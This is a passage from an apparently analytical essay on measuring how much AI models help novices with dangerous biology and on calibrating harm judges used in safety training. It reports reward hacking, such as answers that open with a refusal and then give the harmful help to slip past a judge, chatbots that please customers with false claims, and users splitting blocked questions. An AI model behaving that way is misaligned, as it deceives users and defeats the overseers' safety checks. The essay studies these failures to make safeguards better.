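An extra arm could test the judgment more directly. Participants in this arm would use the same model as the full-access group, but the judge would read every answer first and block those it considered harmful. If $p_0$ is the success rate with the internet alone, $p_1$ the rate with full access and $p_w$ the rate with flagged answers withheld, then

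$$\text{share of uplift caught} = \frac{p_1 - p_w}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

Suppose the rates are 20% without access, 35% with full access and 23% with flagged answers withheld. Full access adds 15 percentage points, and withholding the flagged answers removes 12 of them, or 80% of the uplift. The other three points come from answers that the judge didn't flag. Able participants are equally likely to be in any arm, so they don't distort the comparison. The arm with flagged answers withheld would also include people who respond to a blocked answer by rewording the question or splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

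A judge that blocked every answer would prevent all the uplift but be useless, so the trial should also measure how much the blocking interferes with harmless work, for example by giving participants some harmless tasks. One arm could also block the same number of answers at random. If random blocking lowers success on the harmful task from 35% to 32% and the judge's blocking lowers it to 23%, the judge is picking out the answers that help people succeed at it.

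If this arm uses a safe proxy task, a classifier trained to recognise dangerous viruses would block almost nothing, because it should let through advice about a harmless one. The developer would have to instruct the judge to treat the harmless virus as forbidden. The trial would then measure the altered judge's performance, and the developer would have to assume that the original performs equally well on dangerous material.

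There appears to be no published trial that includes this arm and is large enough to measure what a judgment catches. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had published its study the year before. Anthropic's trial compared two groups of eight to ten people, one with only basic internet resources and one that also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Such a trial estimates $p_1 - p_0$ but not $p_w$.

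Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards describes a related test that needed no new participants, in which Anthropic ran its classifiers over material from an internal uplift trial about planning an attack. The classifiers blocked the prompt or a sampled answer in every case, compared with 72.3% for the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% for WMDP, another set of questions related to weapons. Anthropic hadn't expected to block all of either set, because both were built without the most hazardous material. The 100% result is encouraging, but a classifier that reacted only to the topic could also achieve it. The prompts came from people whose earlier questions had received answers, so the test can't show what they would have tried after a refusal. Vaccaro and colleagues also list a trial from this report with 24 people, eight in each condition, which found no significant difference, but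 groups of eight are far too small to estimate a share of uplift.

The Active Site trial and *LLM Novice Uplift* cannot serve as two arms of one comparison, even though the first ran models without safety classifiers and the second left the models' ordinary safeguards on. Their tasks and participants were so different that subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless, and uplift was larger in the study with safeguards.

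The extra arm should also copy what the product does after it flags something. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports benchmark results with the model's safeguards on. When the safeguards intervened in biology tasks, another model, Claude Opus 5, completed them. An attacker using such a product would get the other model's answer instead of a refusal, so an arm that showed only refusals would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

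This design needs more people than an ordinary trial because it has an extra arm and because the gap between $p_1$ and $p_w$ is usually smaller than the gap between $p_1$ and $p_0$. If the judgment catches half of the uplift, detecting that half takes roughly four times as many people per arm. The design also needs a task on which the model clearly helps. On Active Site's main outcome, the group with models did slightly worse than the internet group, so there was no measured uplift to catch.

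### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

For some quantities, a developer can combine a large number of cheap labels with a small number of trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the cheap labels and subtract the average error found in a checked sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr).$$

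Here $f$ is the easily obtained label, $Y$ is the trusted label, $N$ is the number of unchecked examples, and $n$ is the number of checked examples.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 answers contain advice that would work. The judge labels 22% of them as working. Specialists check another 200 answers and find that 20% would work, while the judge labels 23% of the same 200 as working. The judge's figure is three points too high on the checked answers, so subtracting three points from 22% gives a corrected estimate of 19%. If the judge and the specialists disagreed on ten of the 200 answers, eight of which the judge wrongly labeled as working, the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 points. The specialists' 200 labels alone would give a margin of about 5.5 points. With 32 disagreements instead of ten, the margin would be about the same as without the judge.

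*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, $\lambda$. A weight of zero ignores the judge's labels, and the weight should be higher when the judge is good. For any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the trusted labels alone.

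The method doesn't work for uplift because a trial gives a result for each group, not a trusted label for each answer. The developer could count each model as one example, with the trial result as its label. But then $n$ might be six, and the standard method assumes that the checked and unchecked examples come from the same population. That assumption fails because the models with finished trials are older than the models without them. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain kinds of difference between checked and unchecked examples, but the developer would have to know how the new models differ from the old ones, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

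Prediction-powered inference can still estimate how often a model's answers are correct, using specialists' checks as the trusted labels. But a trial would have to test whether novices ask the right questions and can carry out the advice.

### Why an old fit may not suit a new model

A calibration fitted to 2025 models works for a 2026 model only if a score of 7 represents as much help from the new model as it did from the older ones. That may not hold if the judge gives high scores to confident, detailed protocols whether or not they are right. If 40% of the old models' high-scoring protocols were correct and 80% of the new models' are, the same score now goes with about twice as much useful advice, and the old calibration would underestimate uplift just as the models became more dangerous. This is a realistic worry, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several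 of the mistakes that had held back Active Site's participants.

People may also get better at questioning chatbots, which would increase uplift even if the answers stayed the same. The control group's resources may improve too, which would reduce uplift. And if the developer replaces the judge, a rule fitted to the old judge's scores no longer applies. Developers should keep the answers from each trial as well as the scores, so that a new judge can rate the same text.

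New models may also score higher than any model in the data. In the example with six trials and a perfect judge, the prediction is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 for a model one standard deviation above the average, and about 2.4 for a model three standard deviations above it. At three standard deviations, a predicted ratio of 3 would therefore have an interval from about 1.2 to 7. This assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the observed scores, which the data can't show.

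A fair test of a calibration is to predict each trial's result using only earlier trials. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tested its predictions on 27 models, using only data from before each model's release. Its task was easier than predicting trial results, because it predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a regular check for each new version of a system. They collect a few trusted labels and test whether the average error is zero:

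$$E[Y - f(S, X)] = 0.$$

In the experiment, the calibration passed for three of the new versions and failed for one deliberately designed to be unhelpful. The calibrated scores overstated that version's true quality by 0.31. After such a failure, a developer should recalibrate or stop making claims about that version's absolute level. A version that learned to please the judge during training could fail in the same way.

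For uplift, collecting trusted labels means running another trial, and one trial is a weak check. In the six-trial example, the new result has a standard error of 0.32 and the prediction has one of about 0.2, so the two ratios would have to differ by a factor of more than about 2 for the difference to be statistically significant. One new trial might justify moving the whole line up or down, but it can't show whether the slope has changed.

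Developers should record exactly what each trial compared, or they may combine results that aren't comparable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative. If two trials differ in several of these, a change in results between them is weak evidence that the calibration is out of date.

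### How often to repeat the trials

The account METR published of the Active Site trial suggests running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, and more often over time. Developers would test each new model with benchmarks and use the trials to check that the benchmarks still mean what they seem to mean. The same schedule could work for harm judgments, and it would fit some existing routines. Anthropic said in a February 2026 report that it expects to publish an assessment of its models' risks and safeguards every three to six months, so a new trial could inform at least every second assessment.

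Even with a trial every six months, the public might not see a result for a model until about 14 months after its release. The Active Site trial started on 26 June 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. A model released just after one trial began would not be tested until the next, six months later, and that trial could take as long to report. The developer could see the result sooner, and according to METR's account, later trials should be faster because researchers now know how to run them.

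The account suggests running a continuous trial during periods when developers need constant evidence, with new participants recruited as new models come out. Researchers would have to compare participants who use a model only with controls recruited at about the same time, because the internet and the public's experience with chatbots change. Each comparison would be small at first, but the developer could follow the evidence as it built up instead of waiting for a fixed date.

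The twice-yearly plan depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a company runs a model on its own computers and a trial later finds more uplift than the judge predicted, the company can tighten the safeguards for everyone. It will have accepted a higher risk for a few months, which is tolerable if misuse is unlikely, according to METR's account. However, the company can't take back dangerous instructions that people have already received.

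A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can't correct the mistake, because it can't change or recall the copies people already have. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards. According to METR's account, the plan also fails if the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long. In these cases the trial has to come before the release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should test the model with its safeguards removed and base its decision on the upper end of the estimated uplift.

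## Why trial results cannot be the training signal, and how they can inform it

A calibration estimates how much a finished model will help people. Safety training happens before the model is finished, and it needs a score for every answer the model produces along the way. A trial can't provide these scores, but its results can be used to improve the graders that do.

### How harm scores enter training

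OpenAI's safe-completions method for GPT-5 multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, each from 0 to 1:

$$r = h \times s.$$

The graders read the user's request and the model's final answer, but not its private reasoning. An answer that fully follows the written policy gets a safety score of 1, and a severe or definite violation gets 0. Borderline answers that could do little harm fall in between. Yuan and colleagues count an answer as helpful if it does what the user asked, but also if it clearly explains why the model won't and offers safe alternatives. With invented scores, four answers to the same risky question might earn these rewards:

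| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Training would push the model towards the general overview. A reward based only on whether the model refused would have favoured the bare refusal.

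OpenAI used another model judge to rate how harmful the remaining unsafe answers were, based on how severe the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement. Yuan and colleagues also did not test whether a novice gets less far with the general overview than with the full instructions, which a trial could measure.

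OpenAI still uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure for GPT-6 Astra. It has also trained Astra to be stricter with users its systems flag as potentially high risk, so the model may refuse one person a biology answer it would give to another.

Other recent rewards differ mainly in which text they score, and none depends on what a person managed to do afterwards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades the answer and the model's private reasoning separately, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete, usable help with the harmful request. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) bases its reward on a classifier's estimated probability of safety and has a second model score needless refusals from 0 to 10. The reward in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) covers a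 whole conversation, which should help with harm that builds up over many messages.

### Why a trial can't take the grader's place

**Volume.** Even a small training run needs a great many scores. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two small models for 300 steps at a time. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 requests, which makes 76,800 answers per run, and the main judge scored a run for about $2. Suppose a developer needed only 50,000 labels, and each cost as much as one participant in the Active Site trial:

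$$50{,}000 \times \$12{,}400 = \$620 \text{ million}.$$

If three quarters of the trial's cost were fixed regardless of how many people took part, the total would still be about $157 million. Both figures understate the cost, because a participant's result isn't a label for any particular answer.

**Delay.** Active Site's participants worked for eight weeks, while training changes the model at every step. If training continued during the trial, the result would describe a version of the model that the developer had already replaced. If training waited for a new trial after each of 300 steps, it would take

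$$300 \times 8 = 2{,}400 \text{ weeks},$$

or about 46 years. Running a trial after every 100 steps would cut this to 24 weeks, but the model would then have no new information for the 99 steps in between.

**Credit.** Training has to know which answers to make less likely. In the Active Site trial, 77 people had access to models over 39 sessions, and Hong and colleagues report an average of 23 prompts a day. That gives up to

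$$77 \times 39 \times 23 \approx 69{,}000$$

prompts behind a single comparison between two groups. (The true number is probably lower, since some people missed sessions.) The comparison can't show which of the 69,000 answers helped. If the developer rewarded or penalised them all equally, a correct explanation of how to grow cells would get the same treatment as a wrong DNA sequence.

Labeling each answer with its participant's own result would help a little, but up to about 900 answers would still share one label. A computer can learn chess from wins and losses alone, without being told which moves were good, but it can play millions of games, whereas a trial supplies only a few dozen results. Suppose one excellent answer raises one participant's chance of success by five percentage points. The expected success rate of a group of 77 then rises by $5/77$, or about 0.065 points. The group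 with models had a success rate of 5.2%, and chance alone produces a standard error of about 2.5 points at that rate, nearly 40 times the increase from the excellent answer.

Using trial results as the training signal would raise an ethical problem. A model learns to avoid harmful answers partly by producing them and getting low scores. If the scores came from trials, people would repeatedly have to receive those answers and try to use them. Before training, one of the models Lee and colleagues used gave harmful help on 28.7% of a standard set of 300 harmful requests. At that rate, 50,000 trial answers to such requests would include about 14,000 harmful ones.

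A safe proxy task avoids this, but training on its results would reward the model whenever a novice failed to grow ordinary cells. The model could get that reward as easily by giving bad advice as by refusing, so the developer might end up with a model that misleads biology students.

The objections about cost, delay and credit assignment are weaker for short persuasion experiments, because a developer could plausibly collect thousands of outcomes and trace each one to a few messages. The ethical objection would remain, since the model would have to keep trying to manipulate people to learn not to manipulate them.

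### What a trial can change

A trial can show where a rubric goes wrong. The advice in the Active Site trial was usable for growing cells but faulty for cloning. A rubric that gives its top harm score to complete and specific instructions could rate both as equally dangerous. The developer could add a check on the sequences, perhaps with software, so that the judge could tell working instructions from broken ones.

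If the developer applies this correction only to the safety grader, training could favour confident, broken protocols. Suppose the safety grader learns to recognise a broken protocol and gives it a safety score of 1, while the helpfulness grader still gives it 0.9. The reward is then 0.9, well above the 0.6 for a general overview with safe alternatives. To prevent this, the developer can correct the helpfulness grader too, or use the corrected harm score only to measure risk and keep penalising any attempt at a full dangerous protocol during training.

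Trials could also show how much weight to give different kinds of content. OpenAI's policy considers whether an answer provides procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. Suppose that 30% of participants succeed with full access to a model, 28% when the developer withholds procedures, and 22% when it withholds troubleshooting instead. Withholding procedures lowers the success rate by two percentage points and withholding troubleshooting lowers it by eight, perhaps because people can find procedures online but can't find out why their own cells died. A judge might reasonably give troubleshooting four times as much weight. The developer should also try withholding both, because people may use one to make up for the lack of the other.

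Finally, trial results can be kept out of training and used only to check the model. OpenAI does something similar when it tests Astra's resistance to trick prompts. Half of the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data. If Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on, it should do worse on that half.

A trial loses some of this independence once the developer has adjusted the judge to fit its result, so their agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. Trials are too expensive to reserve many for testing alone, so a sensible compromise is to use each one twice. The developer would first record the current judge's prediction and compare it with the result. Only then would they use the data to revise the judge, and the next trial would test the revised version.

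### Setting a refusal threshold

Trial results may be most useful for deciding how high a harm score has to be before the model refuses. Whoever sets that threshold has to consider needless refusals as well as missed harm. In an invented example, a model has a million harmless conversations about microbiology a year and 100 with people who want to cause harm, one conversation each. A judge scores every conversation from 0 to 10. The last column, which comes from a calibration based on trials, shows how much a harmful user's chance of success rises if the model answers.

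| Harm score | Harmless conversations | Harmful users | Gain in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 900,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 4–5 | 70,000 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 6–7 | 25,000 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 8–10 | 5,000 | 40 | 2 |

The developer must also decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one successful attack. Take 500,000 for the example. The total cost of a threshold is then

$$\text{cost} = \text{needless refusals} + 500{,}000 \times \text{expected extra attacks}.$$

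| Model refuses from | Needless refusals | Expected extra attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 30,000 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 0.17 | 90,000 |
| Never | 0 | 0.97 | 485,000 |

The best of these options is to refuse at scores of 6 and above. Now suppose a new trial shows that most answers scored 6 or 7 contain serious errors, so the gain is 0.1 points instead of 0.5. Refusing at 8 and above would then lead to a loss of 30,000, while the loss from refusing at 6 and above would still be 40,000. The developer could raise the threshold to 8 and answer 25,000 more harmless conversations a year.

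This would be a mistake if the estimate of 0.1 were too low. The two thresholds cost the same when the gain in the 6–7 band is

$$\frac{25{,}000}{30 \times 500{,}000} \approx 0.17 \text{ percentage points},$$

so the developer should loosen the threshold only if the upper end of the estimate is below 0.17. No affordable trial could measure such a small gain directly. The figure would have to come from larger effects in a laboratory, combined with assumptions about how few attackers would get that far, and both add uncertainty.

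How bad we judge an attack to be matters just as much. If one attack is as bad as five million needless refusals, then with the original gains, the total harm equals 100,000 needless refusals when refusing from 4 and 130,000 when refusing from 6. The stricter threshold is then better, although the evidence about uplift hasn't changed.

The same arithmetic can justify a stricter threshold for flagged users. Suppose flagging picks out 10 of the 20 harmful users in the 4–5 band and 700 of the 70,000 harmless conversations. Answering the flagged group adds 0.01 expected attacks. At the original rate, that is as bad as refusing 5,000 harmless conversations, but refusing the group means refusing only 700. Answering the rest also adds 0.01 expected attacks, but refusing them would mean refusing 69,300 harmless conversations. The model should therefore refuse the flagged users and answer the others.

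Training can also shift a model's behaviour further than the developer intended. Lee and colleagues rewarded their models for not refusing harmless requests. Even so, one model's refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 17.9% before training to 47.8% after one run and 76.9% after another. The other model's refusal rate fell. Developers therefore need to count needless refusals again after training, whatever threshold they chose.

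In its account of the Active Site trial, METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly so there is time to reduce how often they wrongly block scientific questions. METR also suggests thinking in advance about which results should trigger the use of these safeguards. In the example, the developer would write down the 0.17 before the trial began.

### Why training against a judge can break its calibration

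A calibration describes the mix of answers that the developer fitted it on, and training changes that mix. Suppose that answers with a harm score of 2 are of two kinds. Most are real refusals, which don't help a novice at all. The others open with a refusal but then give the help anyway, and they raise a novice's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The judge gives both kinds a 2 because it pays too much attention to the opening. If 5% of these answers are disguised help, the average gain is

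$$0.05 \times 10 = 0.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

and a good calibration will say so. Training then rewards answers that score low for harm and high for helpfulness. Disguised help does well on both, so it becomes more common. Once it makes up 30% of the answers that score 2, the average gain is three points, or six times what the calibration predicts. The judge itself hasn't changed.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. A 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared an imperfect reward with a more trusted one and found that over-optimisation tends to grow predictably as training goes on. Lee and colleagues looked for the problem in safety training. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Before training, in one collection, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently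 flagged a harmless one. Because all of Jev's confident errors let harmful answers through, a model in training could exploit them by shifting its harmful answers towards the kinds Jev missed.

The researchers rewarded each answer to a harmful request with one minus Jev's probability of harm. They used two other judges only to measure the results. According to the main measuring judge, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful requests in the main run. They fell in all 11 runs that used this reward, and seven of the falls were statistically significant. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so Jev missed a larger share of what remained. A developer who assumed that Jev still caught the same fraction of harmful answers would have been too optimistic.

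When the researchers made a small change to the reward, turning Jev's probability into a pass or fail, confidently missed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. The rate of harmful help on the standard set of harmful requests still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have concluded that training had worked.

In another run, which used an open classifier as the reward, missed harm roughly doubled according to one measuring judge. Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The other measuring judge flagged only 18 of these 310 answers as unsafe, so a developer relying on that judge alone would have missed the change.

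The size of these effects is uncertain. When two people checked answers from runs that used Jev's probability, they judged only 13.3% of the suspected misses to be harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. They didn't check the pass-or-fail runs, where the problem seemed worst. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, a stronger judge may not solve the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten answers that Jev had confidently passed but the human check had found harmful.

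Developers can slow the drift by penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. A common form of the reward is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the grader's score for answer $y$ to request $x$. The fraction compares how likely the trained model and the starting model are to write that answer. A larger $\beta$ keeps the answers closer to those in the calibration, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

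When specialists recheck the calibration after training, their sample should include answers with low harm scores, because over-optimisation against the judge produces harmful answers that receive low scores. This problem may get harder as models improve. OpenAI now looks for cases where Astra reasons about how it will be graded, and a model that reasons this way might find a judge's weaknesses without much trial and error.

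### Simulating what happens after the answer

Another option is to simulate the outcome and base the model's reward on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight simulation in *RLHS*. They trained shopping chatbots that had information customers lacked about three products. In the ordinary version, simulated customers compared chatbots straight after the conversation, while in the hindsight version they first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

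The researchers scored each purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it had the feature, with the top score for the lowest price. Buying nothing scored 0. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to please customers with false claims. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average purchase score was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead produced a satisfaction rating of 0.41 and a purchase score of 0.18. Real people also did better with a hindsight-trained chatbot. In a study with 200 participants, 23% of those who used it regretted their choice, compared with 64% of those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The two groups had given their chatbots almost the same ratings before learning the outcome.

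A developer could simulate a novice who reads the model's answers and attempts a dangerous task, then penalise the model if the novice succeeds. This would be cheap, give a result for each conversation, and avoid showing people dangerous answers. It would also come closer to measuring uplift than a judge that scores only the text.

But the shopping result may not carry over to laboratory work. To simulate a purchase, the computer only has to look up whether a television has the right resolution, whereas simulating laboratory work requires it to predict whether cells will survive after a beginner has misread an instruction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

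The method's main protection is also weaker when the method is used to judge harm. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do little damage because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. This is plausible when the simulator takes the outcome from a product list. But a laboratory simulator would have to work out the consequences of the model's own instructions, so its errors could depend on what the model says. If it wrongly predicted that a working method would fail, training would favour answers that used this method, and the model would be over-optimised against the simulator's errors.

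Even the hindsight-trained shopping chatbot exploited gaps in its simulation. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot presented a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer learned whether the purchased dishwasher met the requirement, but not what the alternatives offered. Similarly, a harm simulation that covered only the first week of a project could miss an answer that became useful in the fifth week.

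The evidence that simulated customers behave like real ones is also weak. In each of ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. But a simulator that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would have about an 11% chance of matching all ten. Simulated users in other studies have differed from real people in ways that would matter in a laboratory, such as giving more information at the start.

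Before relying on simulation to judge harm, a developer would have to show that it predicts the results of real trials, including how often novices succeed without a model and at which steps they fail. The developer should make these predictions before the results are public, because a recent language model's training data may include reports of the Active Site trial. The simulation would also have to predict which of several models helps people most, and its predictions would have to stay accurate after a model has been trained against it. Only a real trial of the trained model could fully test whether they did.

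A simulator that passed these tests for dangerous work could also help attackers. If it could reliably predict why an attempt would fail, an attacker could use it to find and fix mistakes. The developer would have to guard it at least as carefully as the model it was helping to train. In the meantime, developers could use simulations to choose which models and safeguards to test in the next trial. An error in that choice might waste money, but it wouldn't change what the model learns.
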